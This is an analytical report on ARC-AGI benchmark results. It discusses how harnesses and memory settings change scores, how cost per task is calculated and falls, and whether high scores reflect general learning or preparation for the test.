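With the adapter, every step down in reasoning made the run more expensive. The Standard harness showed the same pattern, except at Low. The likely reason is again that a model makes more moves when it reasons less. Each move resends the record of the game so far, and ARC Prize pays for the model to read it again.

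The reasoning setting changed the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and Max reasoning.

The row for no reasoning also complicates OpenAI's account, because the adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even though the model had no private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain must come from something else. Compaction is the obvious candidate, because the summary can preserve what the model learned from boards that the Standard harness would have deleted. The two harnesses may also differ in ways that ARC Prize doesn't describe.

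ARC Prize also compared speed and token use on the 167 cases that Astra solved in both harnesses. The adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. There would be 480 cases in total if Astra played all 80 public and semi-private games at all six settings, so the comparison mostly covers games that Astra could solve even with a poor memory.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described ARC-AGI-3 as saturated at 99.9%. News outlets, including TNW, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large gain for two months, but it leaves a good deal of the test unsolved.

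### Outside harnesses on the public games

Anyone can build a harness and try it on the 25 public games. ARC Prize lists such attempts on a separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts general-purpose systems that others can reproduce. The table gives a selection of the ARC-AGI-3 scores, which the makers report themselves.

| Harness | Date (2026) | Public-set score | Cost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
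| Read-Grep-Bash Agent | 13 March | 50.2% | — | Searches the game's log with code |
| Human Intelligence Harness | 14 April | 95.3% | — | People build their own insight into the software |
| OpenClaw | 15 May | 5.2% | $2,912 | General agent with memory and code tools |
| OPINE-World | 1 July | 78.4% | $1,040 | One agent plays, another writes a simulation |
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 | Writes and checks a simulation, then plans in it |
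| Retrodict | 19 July | 99.9% | $654 | Tests each theory against all past boards |
| Tycho | 29 July | 100.0% | $2,986 | Can hand the simulation to a second agent |

Two harnesses that the page doesn't list also did very well. Schema scored about 99% and NVIDIA's AVO 100%.

Several of these systems write a program that imitates the game. Tycho, by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, keeps one growing conversation per game and can ask a builder agent for such a program. The program predicts the next board after each move, and any mismatch with a recorded board shows that the program is wrong. Once its predictions match all the recorded boards, the model can try long sequences of moves in the simulation and play only the best one in the real game. RHAE counts only real moves, so the simulated ones don't lower the score.

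Memory and tools alone were not enough for a high score, since OpenClaw had both and scored only 5.2% when ARC Prize adapted it to the games in May. The high scores mostly date from July, when much stronger models were also coming out, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from better harnesses.

### Why public-set scores don't compare with official ones

ARC Prize's own Human Intelligence Harness scored 95.3% when the best official score was about 0.5%. This shows how much people can add to a score by putting their own understanding of the games into the software. Nobody can do that for games they haven't seen, so official scores come from hidden games.

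Builders of outside harnesses can watch their system fail on a public game, change the software and run it again, even if they don't intend to write any answers into it. ARC Prize runs a model once on the semi-private games and reports the result.

A model can score much higher when it has lessons from earlier runs. In *ARC-AGI Arcade*, by the software company Agno, GPT-5.6 scored 100% in "warm" runs, which reused such lessons. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, scored 37.33% without lessons and 96.42% with lessons from GPT-5.6. Agno presents this as a cheap way for a company to pass on what its best model has learned, and it may well be useful for that. But the human baseline comes from people who had never seen the game, so it isn't a like-for-like comparison for a model that has notes on the game.

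The public and semi-private sets also differ in difficulty, and no fixed correction would account for this. ARC Prize expects semi-private scores to be higher than public ones on ARC-AGI-3, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness. When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets on ARC-AGI-3, but only three on ARC-AGI-2.

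The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3%, from the public games with OpenAI's settings, with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, from the semi-private games in the Standard harness. Because both the games and the setup differed, these scores can't establish which model was better.

The same caution applies to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, in which Opus 5 plays through a vendor's software. The model's official score is 30.16%, so far below 99.95% that the software surely helped, but how much it would help on unseen games is unknown.

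### Searching the past instead of summarising it

Alexis Fox and colleagues presented another solution to the memory problem in the paper that won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper track. According to Faisal, their system gives the model a complete history of what it saw and did, which the model searches with code. Fox, Junlin Wang, Paul Rosu and Bhuwan Dhingra had already entered the Read-Grep-Bash Agent on the community leaderboard, where the entry is dated twelve days before the benchmark's launch. The agent is named after three programming operations: reading a file, searching it for a pattern and running commands.

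Unlike compaction, a searchable log loses nothing. A summary keeps only what seemed important when the model wrote it, and a model that doesn't yet understand a game is a poor judge of what is important. In ar25, Opus 4.7 discovered only at move 227 that the mirror line could move. With a full log, a model could then find every earlier board on which the line had shifted and check what caused it. The Standard harness would have dropped most of those boards by then.

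A log can also reduce token use, because the model reads only the parts it needs. Strands Agents built on PRO-LONG, the research harness in which Astra wrote its own maze-solving programs, and both work this way. The PRO-LONG research found that storing the history outside the conversation used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses, Schema and WorldModeler, at similar scores.

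Fox and colleagues' approach is also less specific to ARC than simulating a grid game, because many long tasks produce a record that an agent can search, but few have rules simple enough to copy exactly in a short program.

### Which setup is fair?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on two grounds. First, it gives models from every company the same interface, so differences in score come from the models. Second, it supplies all the information needed to win and leaves the model to decide what to write down, which ARC Prize believes should be enough for a future AGI to solve the games. Past results partly support this defense, since models such as Astra scored higher partly because their notes became shorter and more precise. The Standard harness therefore tests the skill of deciding what to remember.

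OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with a set of choices about memory, prompts and interfaces, and that a minimal setup is one of those choices. It recommends testing models with the settings its customers use. On this view, the Standard harness tests Astra in conditions that OpenAI did not train it for and does not sell it in.

An early forum critique, *momom2's Shortform*, compared ARC Prize's refusal to allow harnesses to forbidding models on ARC-AGI-1 from using chain-of-thought, the written intermediate reasoning that made o3 possible. The comparison is reasonable for retained reasoning, which every customer can switch on, but weaker for software written specifically for these games.

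The Decoder reported that François Chollet made much the same distinction when he responded to OpenAI's experiment. He ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could create a "parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

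Even the common setup may not have been the same for every model. The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered Claude. If it did, part of Opus 5's lead in July came from the difference in interfaces.

ARC Prize's policy is to test people and machines by the same procedure as far as it can. Its human players had no notepaper and no code, but they did remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A model that keeps its reasoning between moves is closer to their situation than one that starts afresh on every move, which favours OpenAI on this point. The same argument counts against Tycho and other systems that write simulations, since the human players had no such tool.

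### Which number should a forecaster follow?

ARC Prize's position implies tracking the Standard score. That series goes back to March 2026, so it shows a trend, and the leading models still had about 20 points to gain in November. It is the better number for comparing companies or judging how fast models improve without help. But ARC Prize revised the prompt in June to invite models to pass on notes, and companies can now train their models to write better notes, so a rising score could partly reflect that training.

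OpenAI's position implies tracking the Provider Adapter score, which is closer to what a customer can use. Someone who wants to know when AI systems could learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people should care about systems with their memory switched on, because companies deploy those. But the first adapter score ARC Prize published was already 99.9%, so a forecaster can date that result to September 2026 at the latest but can't see a trend.

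For timelines, the gap between the two harnesses can be measured in weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July and scored 38.3% with its memory kept, although on the public games. The record in the Standard harness passed that level between Opus 5 on 24 July (30.2%) and Astra on 2 September (62.7%). Keeping the model's memory therefore brought that score forward by two to eight weeks. The difference was larger near the top of the scale. Astra reached 99.9% with the adapter on 2 September, and eleven weeks later no model had passed about 81% without it.

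Outside harnesses gave an even earlier signal. Baseline1 reported 99.0% on the public games seven weeks before Astra's adapter result, and Fox and colleagues reported 50.2% in March, when the best official score was 0.5%. Similarly, on ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq's extra software reached a score shortly before a model did so alone. Although nobody had verified these results, they were the best available evidence that the models were already close to being able to play the games.

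## What does a falling cost per task show?

The cost of reaching a given ARC score has fallen faster than scores have risen. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $4,560 per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, and in July 2026 an open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 89.0% at $0.02.

These figures show how quickly an ability became cheap enough to use widely. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems became more efficient learners, because the size of each drop depends heavily on the starting run and price list, and cost per task leaves out most of the factors in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

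### How ARC Prize calculates cost

For commercial models, ARC Prize counts the tokens a model reads and writes during a test and multiplies them by the developer's public price. With *N* tasks, and prices in dollars per million tokens,

$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{\text{input tokens} \times \text{input price} + \text{output tokens} \times \text{output price}}{1{,}000{,}000 \times N}$$

A model's private reasoning is usually billed as output, which makes up nearly all of the cost. GPT-5.2 costs $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, according to the blogger Simon Willison. If a puzzle takes up 10,000 tokens and the model writes 130,000 in reply, the input costs less than 2 cents and the output costs $1.82.

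ARC Prize uses retail prices because customers pay those, and because it can't see a company's own costs or margins. But a company can sell below cost to attract users, or well above it, so a price change can look like a change in efficiency. *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, a newsletter article, reports that OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026. If nothing else about the model changed, its cost per task also fell by 80%. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, the price cuts made Luna cheaper per task than a DeepSeek model of nearly equal ability.

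The calculation also leaves out spending before the test, including spending on failed designs. ARC Prize sets no limit on the computing or money that goes into training. A company could pay people to write a million practice puzzles without raising its cost per task.

The leaderboard's limit of $10,000 per run works out to $100 per task on ARC-AGI-1, $83 on ARC-AGI-2 and $182 per game on ARC-AGI-3. One reason for the limit is that ARC Prize is a small non-profit, and another is that without a limit, a score would partly measure the size of the budget. The o3 run at $4,560 per task cost $456,000 in total, about 45 times the limit, so the leaderboard excludes it, although ARC Prize's best-known cost comparison starts from that run.

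ARC Prize's testing policy still includes the cap, although all twelve of its GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 exceeded it. Cost still limits what the foundation can measure. When ARC Prize changed the ARC-AGI-3 prompt in June 2026, it did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000.

### One run, three prices

OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so the model had no list price. ARC Prize knew that the larger run had used 5.7 billion tokens on 100 tasks, but it had to estimate the cost using another model's price, and it twice changed the price it used.

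In December 2024, ARC Prize put the cost of a smaller o3 run on 400 public tasks at $6,677 for 111 million tokens, or about $60 per million. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which was about ten times higher. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported that the estimate for the larger run had risen from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task, while the *ARC-AGI-2* paper used $20,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed to the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the current estimate of $4,560 per task for the larger run.

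That month ARC Prize also announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had matched the old score at a cost about 390 times lower. Using the earlier estimates, the cost was about 260 or 2,600 times lower. One row of ARC Prize's o3 table still seems to use the spring price. It lists the 400-task run at $66,772, although 111 million tokens at $80 per million would cost $8,880.

### How fast did cost fall?

The table compares pairs of systems with similar scores on the semi-private sets. Its newest entry comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). ARC Prize rounds costs to the nearest cent, so ratios that involve DeepSeek could be off by about 25%.

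| Test | Earlier system | Later system | Time between | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, 87.5%, $4,560 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5%, $11.64 | 12 months | 390 times |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5%, $11.64 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 89.0%, $0.02 | under 8 months | about 580 times |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2%, $15.72 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Low), 62.2%, $1.68 | 6 months | 9 times |
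| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2, 52.9%, $1.90 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Low), 62.2%, $1.68 | 6 months | 1.1 times |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2, 52.9%, $1.90 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 61.4%, $0.04 | under 8 months | about 48 times |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%, $13.62 | GPT-5.5, 85.0%, $1.87 | a few months | 7 times |

The third and fourth rows end with the same Opus 4.8 run and differ only in their starting model. One starts from GPT-5.2 Pro and the other from the ordinary GPT-5.2, which came out in the same release and scored 1.3 points lower. Cost fell ninefold in six months measured from GPT-5.2 Pro, but 12% measured from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.8 also wasn't the cheapest system at its level, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77.1% at $0.96 per task in February.

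Comparing the cheapest known system at each date avoids some of this. The lowest verified price per task for solving more than half of ARC-AGI-2 was about $30 in early December 2025 (Poetiq's refinement loop), $1.90 a few days later, $0.96 in February and $0.04 at the end of July. The price fell by a factor of more than 700 in under eight months, but in three uneven steps, and a trend line fitted to the first two would not have predicted the third.

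### Fewer tokens or cheaper tokens?

The cost per task can fall because a model needs fewer tokens or because each token costs less. Dividing the cost per task by the price per output token gives a rough estimate of how many tokens a system wrote. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.27 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*).

| Test | System | Output price per million | Cost per task | Tokens per task |
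|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | $80 | $4,560 | 57 million |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | $168 | $11.64 | about 69,000 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.27 | $0.02 | about 74,000 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | $168 | $15.72 | about 94,000 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 | $14 | $1.90 | about 136,000 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.27 | $0.04 | about 148,000 |

The o3 figure is ARC Prize's count. The others are slight overestimates because they are calculated as if the whole bill were for output tokens. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so small differences between the figures aren't meaningful.

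The two big falls in cost per task on ARC-AGI-1 had different causes. From o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, the price per token doubled, but the number of tokens per task fell by a factor of more than 800. From GPT-5.2 Pro to DeepSeek, the number of tokens hardly changed, and the price per token fell by a factor of about 620. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek also generated about the same number of tokens, so the 48-fold fall in cost came from the lower price per token.

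Token use fell because GPT-5.2 Pro did not need the o3 preview's many repeated attempts. The o3 preview made 1,024 attempts at every task, each about 56,000 tokens long, and this repetition gave it its last few points. GPT-5.2 Pro's whole output was only a little longer than one of those attempts.

That comparison may make GPT-5.2 Pro look more efficient than it is. Its tokens cost 12 times as much as those of the ordinary GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has disclosed little about how either model works, as *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* notes. If the higher price covers several hidden attempts for each visible one, computing fell by less than the token count did.

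The fall in price is harder to interpret. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 304 billion parameters, and anyone can download it and sell access, so competition should keep its price fairly close to the cost of running it. Its low price therefore suggests a real saving in computing, not just a discount. It isn't public how much of the gap between its price and OpenAI's is OpenAI's profit.

### Why small gains look like huge savings

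Extra spending on the same model buys very little at the top of its range, so a modestly better model can match the old score for a tiny fraction of the cost. Suppose a model's score rises by *b* points each time spending goes up tenfold, and a new model scores *d* points higher at every budget. The new model then reaches the old score at

$$10^{-d/b}$$

of the old cost. The o3 preview scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024. That is 11.8 points for about 170 times the spending, or 5.3 points for each tenfold increase. A model that scored 5.3 points higher at every budget would therefore look ten times cheaper, and one that scored 11.8 points higher would look 170 times cheaper.

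The 170-fold saving and the 11.8-point gain are both accurate measures of the same improvement, but headlines about cost use the saving, which is more dramatic. The curve is even flatter between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, where spending eight times as much adds 1.3 points. This is why the choice between them made such a difference above.

This also means that a cost trend and a score trend for the same models aren't independent evidence, so a forecaster who counts both is mostly counting one improvement twice. The exception is a fall in token prices, which can happen without any gain in ability.

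### What would a person charge?

When ARC Prize published the o3 result, it noted that a person would solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks for about $5 each, while the cheaper o3 setting cost about $27 per task. It expected AI to compete with human work on price fairly soon. GPT-5.2 did so about a year later, on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 games cost far more. ARC Prize paid its participants $115 per session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus a $5 bonus for each completed game. At the 42% completion rate on the public games, that comes to about $35 per completed game, including the bonus.

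| Player | Cost per game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person, pay | $12.78 per attempt, about $35 per finished game | 42% of attempts finished (public games) |
| Person, brain energy only | $0.00067 per attempt | as above |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness, Max | $475 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness, Max | $315 | 98.6% |
| baseline1, an outside harness | $16 | 99.0% (public games, reported by its maker) |

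With the adapter, Astra cost about nine times as much as a person per finished game. On the public games, outside software called baseline1 had already brought the cost per finished game to less than half that of a person.

ARC Prize also estimated the energy a participant's brain uses, because most of the fee pays for the person's time and willingness to take part. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. That much electricity would cost 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. On that basis, Astra cost about 470,000 times as much as a person.

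That ratio is too harsh on the model, because a retail price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit, while the brain figure covers only power. It would be fairer to use the electricity the model's chips consume, but companies rarely publish that for a single run. For an employer choosing between a person and a model, the right comparison is with the person's pay. ARC Prize wants to know how much computation the problem requires, and energy is a closer measure of that.

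Neither human figure includes the decades of experience a participant brought to the session, just as the model's bill leaves out its training.

### Does cost track skill-acquisition efficiency?

On its leaderboard, ARC Prize presents cost per task as a key measure of efficiency and says that intelligence means solving problems with minimal resources. When it first required cost figures in 2024, it called them only an initial proxy and left open which measure would work best. Chollet's formula for intelligence has no term for computation, so a system could become a thousand times cheaper to run without its score changing.

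There is still an argument for counting computation. In *ARC-AGI 2025*, the blogger lewish argues that ARC would not be an interesting benchmark without efficiency as an explicit goal, because anyone can raise a score with enough computing, and a score raised that way doesn't show efficient skill acquisition. On this view, a cost limit excludes systems that succeed by trying everything but doesn't rank the systems that remain.

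A specialised solver can have a very low cost per task without learning efficiently. AlexNot, the program by Case and Danger, cost $0.000035 per task, over 5,000 times less than the winning 2025 competition entry. It scored 13.33% on the public tasks, about the same as the third-placed entry scored on different tasks. By ARC Prize's accounting, AlexNot was even cheaper than a human brain. The median human attempt at a task took 2.3 minutes, during which a brain uses about 0.015 cents' worth of electricity, more than four times AlexNot's cost.

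AlexNot keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each by how many cells it gets wrong and how long it is, and makes new candidates by altering the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on the Core Knowledge the tasks assume, such as movement and counting, suggest what to try.

AlexNot has had almost no practice by Chollet's measure, since it trains on nothing. Its prior knowledge is harder to assess. Case and Danger put their own understanding of grids and objects into the pattern-matchers, and anyone writing such tools for ARC can consult the public tasks. If the matchers contain only the knowledge people are born with, AlexNot is a very efficient learner, though its skill is limited. If they were shaped around ARC puzzles, much of its skill comes from its designers. Its running cost is the same in both cases. A related program, AlexNot-ODE, rediscovered known equations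 in physics, biology and business from sparse and noisy data, which is some evidence for the first possibility.

Vakde's small network, trained from scratch, fits Chollet's definition better because its cost includes training. It scored 44% on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 for 67 cents, or less than a fifth of a cent per task. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, which Vakde wrote under the name mvakde, reports that an earlier version scored 27.5% for $2 and estimates that this was 333 times cheaper than training the Tiny Recursive Model. The newer network matches the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy, so the cost of that result, including training, fell by a factor of about 1,000.

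Vakde aimed for *sample efficiency*, which means learning from few examples. The low cost was partly a side effect, because a small network trains quickly on little data.

But a system that needs little practice can still be expensive to run. CompressARC, the single-puzzle network by Liao and Gu, needs even less practice than Vakde's network, and its use of experience is close to ideal by Chollet's measure. However, it would need more than 130 hours on a consumer graphics card for the 400 puzzles that Vakde's network finished in an hour and a half on a newer card. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1.

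A model can also reach a low cost per task after training on an enormous amount of data. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored twice as high on ARC-AGI-1 as Vakde's network, for about two cents per task, but it had trained on far more text than any person could read. BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model from the AI company Pathway, scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 per task, a figure that excludes the cost of training.

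ARC-AGI-3 measures part of what cost per task leaves out. Action efficiency, which is closer to Chollet's measure than cost is, counts the moves a player needs and so reflects the experience it gains inside a game. Astra used about half as many moves per level as the human baseline, but each attempt cost 25 times what a participant was paid for one. Neither action efficiency nor cost includes the experience Astra had before the game started.

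Token counts are the most useful part of the cost record for judging ability, because they don't depend on prices. A model that needs 69,000 tokens where another needed 57 million is making better guesses. Better guesses can come from a greater ability to handle new puzzles or from long practice on similar ones, and token counts can't distinguish between the two.

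## Do high scores reflect general learning or preparation for the test?

High ARC scores reflect both general learning and preparation for the test, in proportions that nobody has measured well. Models do worse when researchers change the notation of ARC puzzles or ask for the same rule in another form, which suggests that some of their skill comes from practice on similar puzzles. But they keep much of their skill on altered puzzles, and leaked test items can't explain the best results. This matters for timelines because a better general learner should soon do well at other tasks, while practice on grid puzzles may only make a model better at grid puzzles.

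### What is knowledge overfitting?

A model overfits when it learns the details of its training examples instead of the general pattern, so it does badly on new ones. ARC's hidden test sets guard against the simplest form of this, since a model can't memorise answers it has never seen. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize argued that they no longer guard against a subtler form, which Chollet and colleagues call knowledge overfitting. The hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, so a model trained on enough similar puzzles may already be familiar with the kind of puzzle a hidden task uses.

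For example, the hard part of the ARC-AGI-2 task with the colour legend is noticing the legend. A model that has already worked through thousands of puzzles with legends only has to recognise another one, so its score is weaker evidence of intelligence by Chollet's definition.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a cheap way to produce this kind of practice. A developer has a model write and solve new puzzles in the ARC format, keeps the solutions that pass a check, trains the model on the reasoning that led to them, and repeats. A program can do the checking, as in Poetiq's refinement loop. The process could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most kinds of task a designer is likely to think of.

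ARC Prize's main evidence of preparation for the test comes from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt gave the model only digits and did not mention ARC or colours, yet its reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC assigns those colours to 3 and 6. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data must be well represented in the model.

The remark strongly suggests that Gemini had seen ARC material, but it is weak evidence that this helped it. The public tasks have been online since 2019, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. ARC Prize said it could not tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it raised scores. It also saw the problem as a side effect of real progress. Reasoning models can adapt to tasks that differ somewhat from their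 training data, and without that ability a model would gain little on hidden tasks from practising on similar ones.

### How practice material reaches a model

The simplest way to prepare a model for the test is to train it on the public tasks, which ARC Prize publishes to teach the format. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on most of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) note in *PotARCin* that Claude Opus 4.6 was reportedly trained on them too, and they think other leading models probably were.

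Synthetic puzzles are a much larger source. Researchers have published programs that generate fresh examples for all 400 original training tasks, and the 2025 Kaggle winners openly trained on synthetic puzzles. The equivalent for ARC-AGI-3 would be training on lookalike games, which ARC Prize calls "domain-specific overfitting." ARC Prize tries to discount gains from such training, but it can't do so reliably because it can't inspect how companies train their commercial models.

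Hidden tasks can also leak, because ARC Prize sends them to company servers. By November 2026, it had been sending out the same 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks for about 20 months.

Leaks can't be the main reason for high scores, though, because the four Kaggle teams that passed 85% in 2026 did so offline, on the private set. Those results don't show how much the teams gained from practising on similar puzzles.

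### Why ARC Prize held back its tests of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required that data sent to the model be retained, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. ARC Prize usually gets a promise that its data won't be retained. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

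ARC Prize's list of results now gives Fable 5 a score of 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, dated 9 June, which is presumably the release date rather than the test date. This score, the first clearly above 85%, was not on the leaderboard that week. By late July, a headline in The Decoder was comparing Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that the two organisations had reached an arrangement by then.

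The episode shows that ARC Prize was willing to go without a score for one of the strongest models to protect its questions, and that the secrecy of the semi-private set depends on each company's data policy.

### Do models score lower on hidden items?

A model that has memorised public items should do better on them than on hidden items of equal difficulty. The table shows some measured gaps.

| Test | System | Public score | Semi-private score |
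|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 competition winner | 39% | 17% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq's refinement loop | over 60% | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | about 1.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 7.8% |

Most of these gaps are weak evidence of memorisation, because the public items were easier. ARC Prize deliberately made the public games easier than the semi-private ones, and gave this as the reason for Opus 4.8's gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap may have the same cause.

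Only ARC-AGI-2 has closely matched sets. Poetiq's scores there differed by at least six points, or about seven tasks, which is twice the gap ARC Prize accepts when it verifies an outside system. The two scores may come from slightly different versions of the software, and chance could explain part of the gap. According to The Decoder, Poetiq noted that many language models do much worse on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks than on its public ones.

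A model could score equally well on public and hidden tasks and still be affected by knowledge overfitting, because practice on a wide range of similar puzzles would raise both scores. Comparing the scores can therefore only reveal memorisation of particular tasks. To find out how much a model depends on familiar kinds of puzzle, researchers have to change the puzzles.

### The same puzzles in different symbols

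A simple change is to replace the digits. ARC's colour codes are arbitrary, so a puzzle keeps the same rule if every 0 becomes an exclamation mark and every 3 an at sign. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute made this change for all ten digits and gave both versions of the public evaluation tasks to GPT-5.2, at medium reasoning effort. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, report two runs of each:

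| Public evaluation set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

On average, GPT-5.2 lost 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2. The group took this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the digits by training on ARC tasks. That is plausible, but models may also handle digits better than punctuation in general, because they see far more tables and grids of numbers. The experiment therefore suggests that familiarity with ARC's notation accounted for at most roughly a sixth of GPT-5.2's ARC-AGI-1 score and a third of its ARC-AGI-2 score. It doesn't test whether the model was also familiar with the kinds of rules that ARC designers favor.

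### Is the model's rule the intended one?

A solver can also reach the right grid through the wrong rule. In the main part of the same study, the group used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for an answer and the rule behind it. Team members then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

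In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input, and a human participant gave that rule. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it treats arbitrary colour codes as quantities and would fail if the same colours came in a different order.

Without extra tools, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when given them as text, while human participants solved 73% when shown them as pictures. But when o3 could run code, about 27% of its correct answers relied on unintended or wrong rules, compared with about 7% for people. The share was also about 27% for Gemini and 19% for Claude.

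The comparison with people is imperfect. The group couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers, and people who saw only numbers might have used some of the same shortcuts. A model also may not have used the rule it stated, although the rule and the answer agreed in over 90% of the cases the group checked. Still, the shortcuts were common enough to matter, because a system that relies on them can score well on ARC and then fail when a similar problem comes in a different form.

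The models did much worse when given the puzzles as images. Without tools, o3's accuracy fell from 77% to 6%. With tools it reached 29%, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so its score with images understated how often it found the rule.

### Can a model use the rule in other ways?

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. In PotARCin, Beger and colleagues tested five other uses on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The model had to:

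- write a program that applies the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, produced the correct grid on 63–89% of tasks but passed all five other tests on only 21–58%. Gemini and Claude produced the correct grid about equally often, but Gemini passed all five other tests on 58% of tasks and Claude on 38%.

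Much of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model with an 85% chance of passing each one independently would pass all five only 44% of the time. To account for this, the researchers compared five different tests with five repeats of the same test, on 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had already passed. They found at least one failure in 25.5% of trials with different tests and 20.2% with repeats. Different tests did expose extra weaknesses, but most of the failures would have shown up by repeating the same test.

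The contradictions are more telling. When a model wrote a correct program for the rule but got one of the other tests wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only about 21% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model had stated the rule correctly but failed to follow it.

The group also wrote 50 new tasks by hand, which the models can't have practised, and on these the models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time. However, the new tasks are probably harder than those of ARC-AGI-1, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. The paper also reports no human scores on the five tests, so we don't know how often a person who solves such a puzzle would pass all five.

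### New puzzles on old concepts

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator that makes new tasks to test ConceptARC's 16 concepts. It combines a scene, a way of choosing objects and an action. For example, it can put red dots around a hollow rectangle, select whatever is inside and recolour it. They used it to make 1,600 tasks, checked each by hand, and gave each ten test inputs instead of ConceptARC's three.

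Eight open-weight reasoning models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new tasks. The researchers say they can't rule out that prior exposure to the old puzzles explains part of the gap, but the new tasks may also be harder. In counting puzzles, for instance, the solver must now show the count as stripes drawn over the grid instead of as a separate bar.

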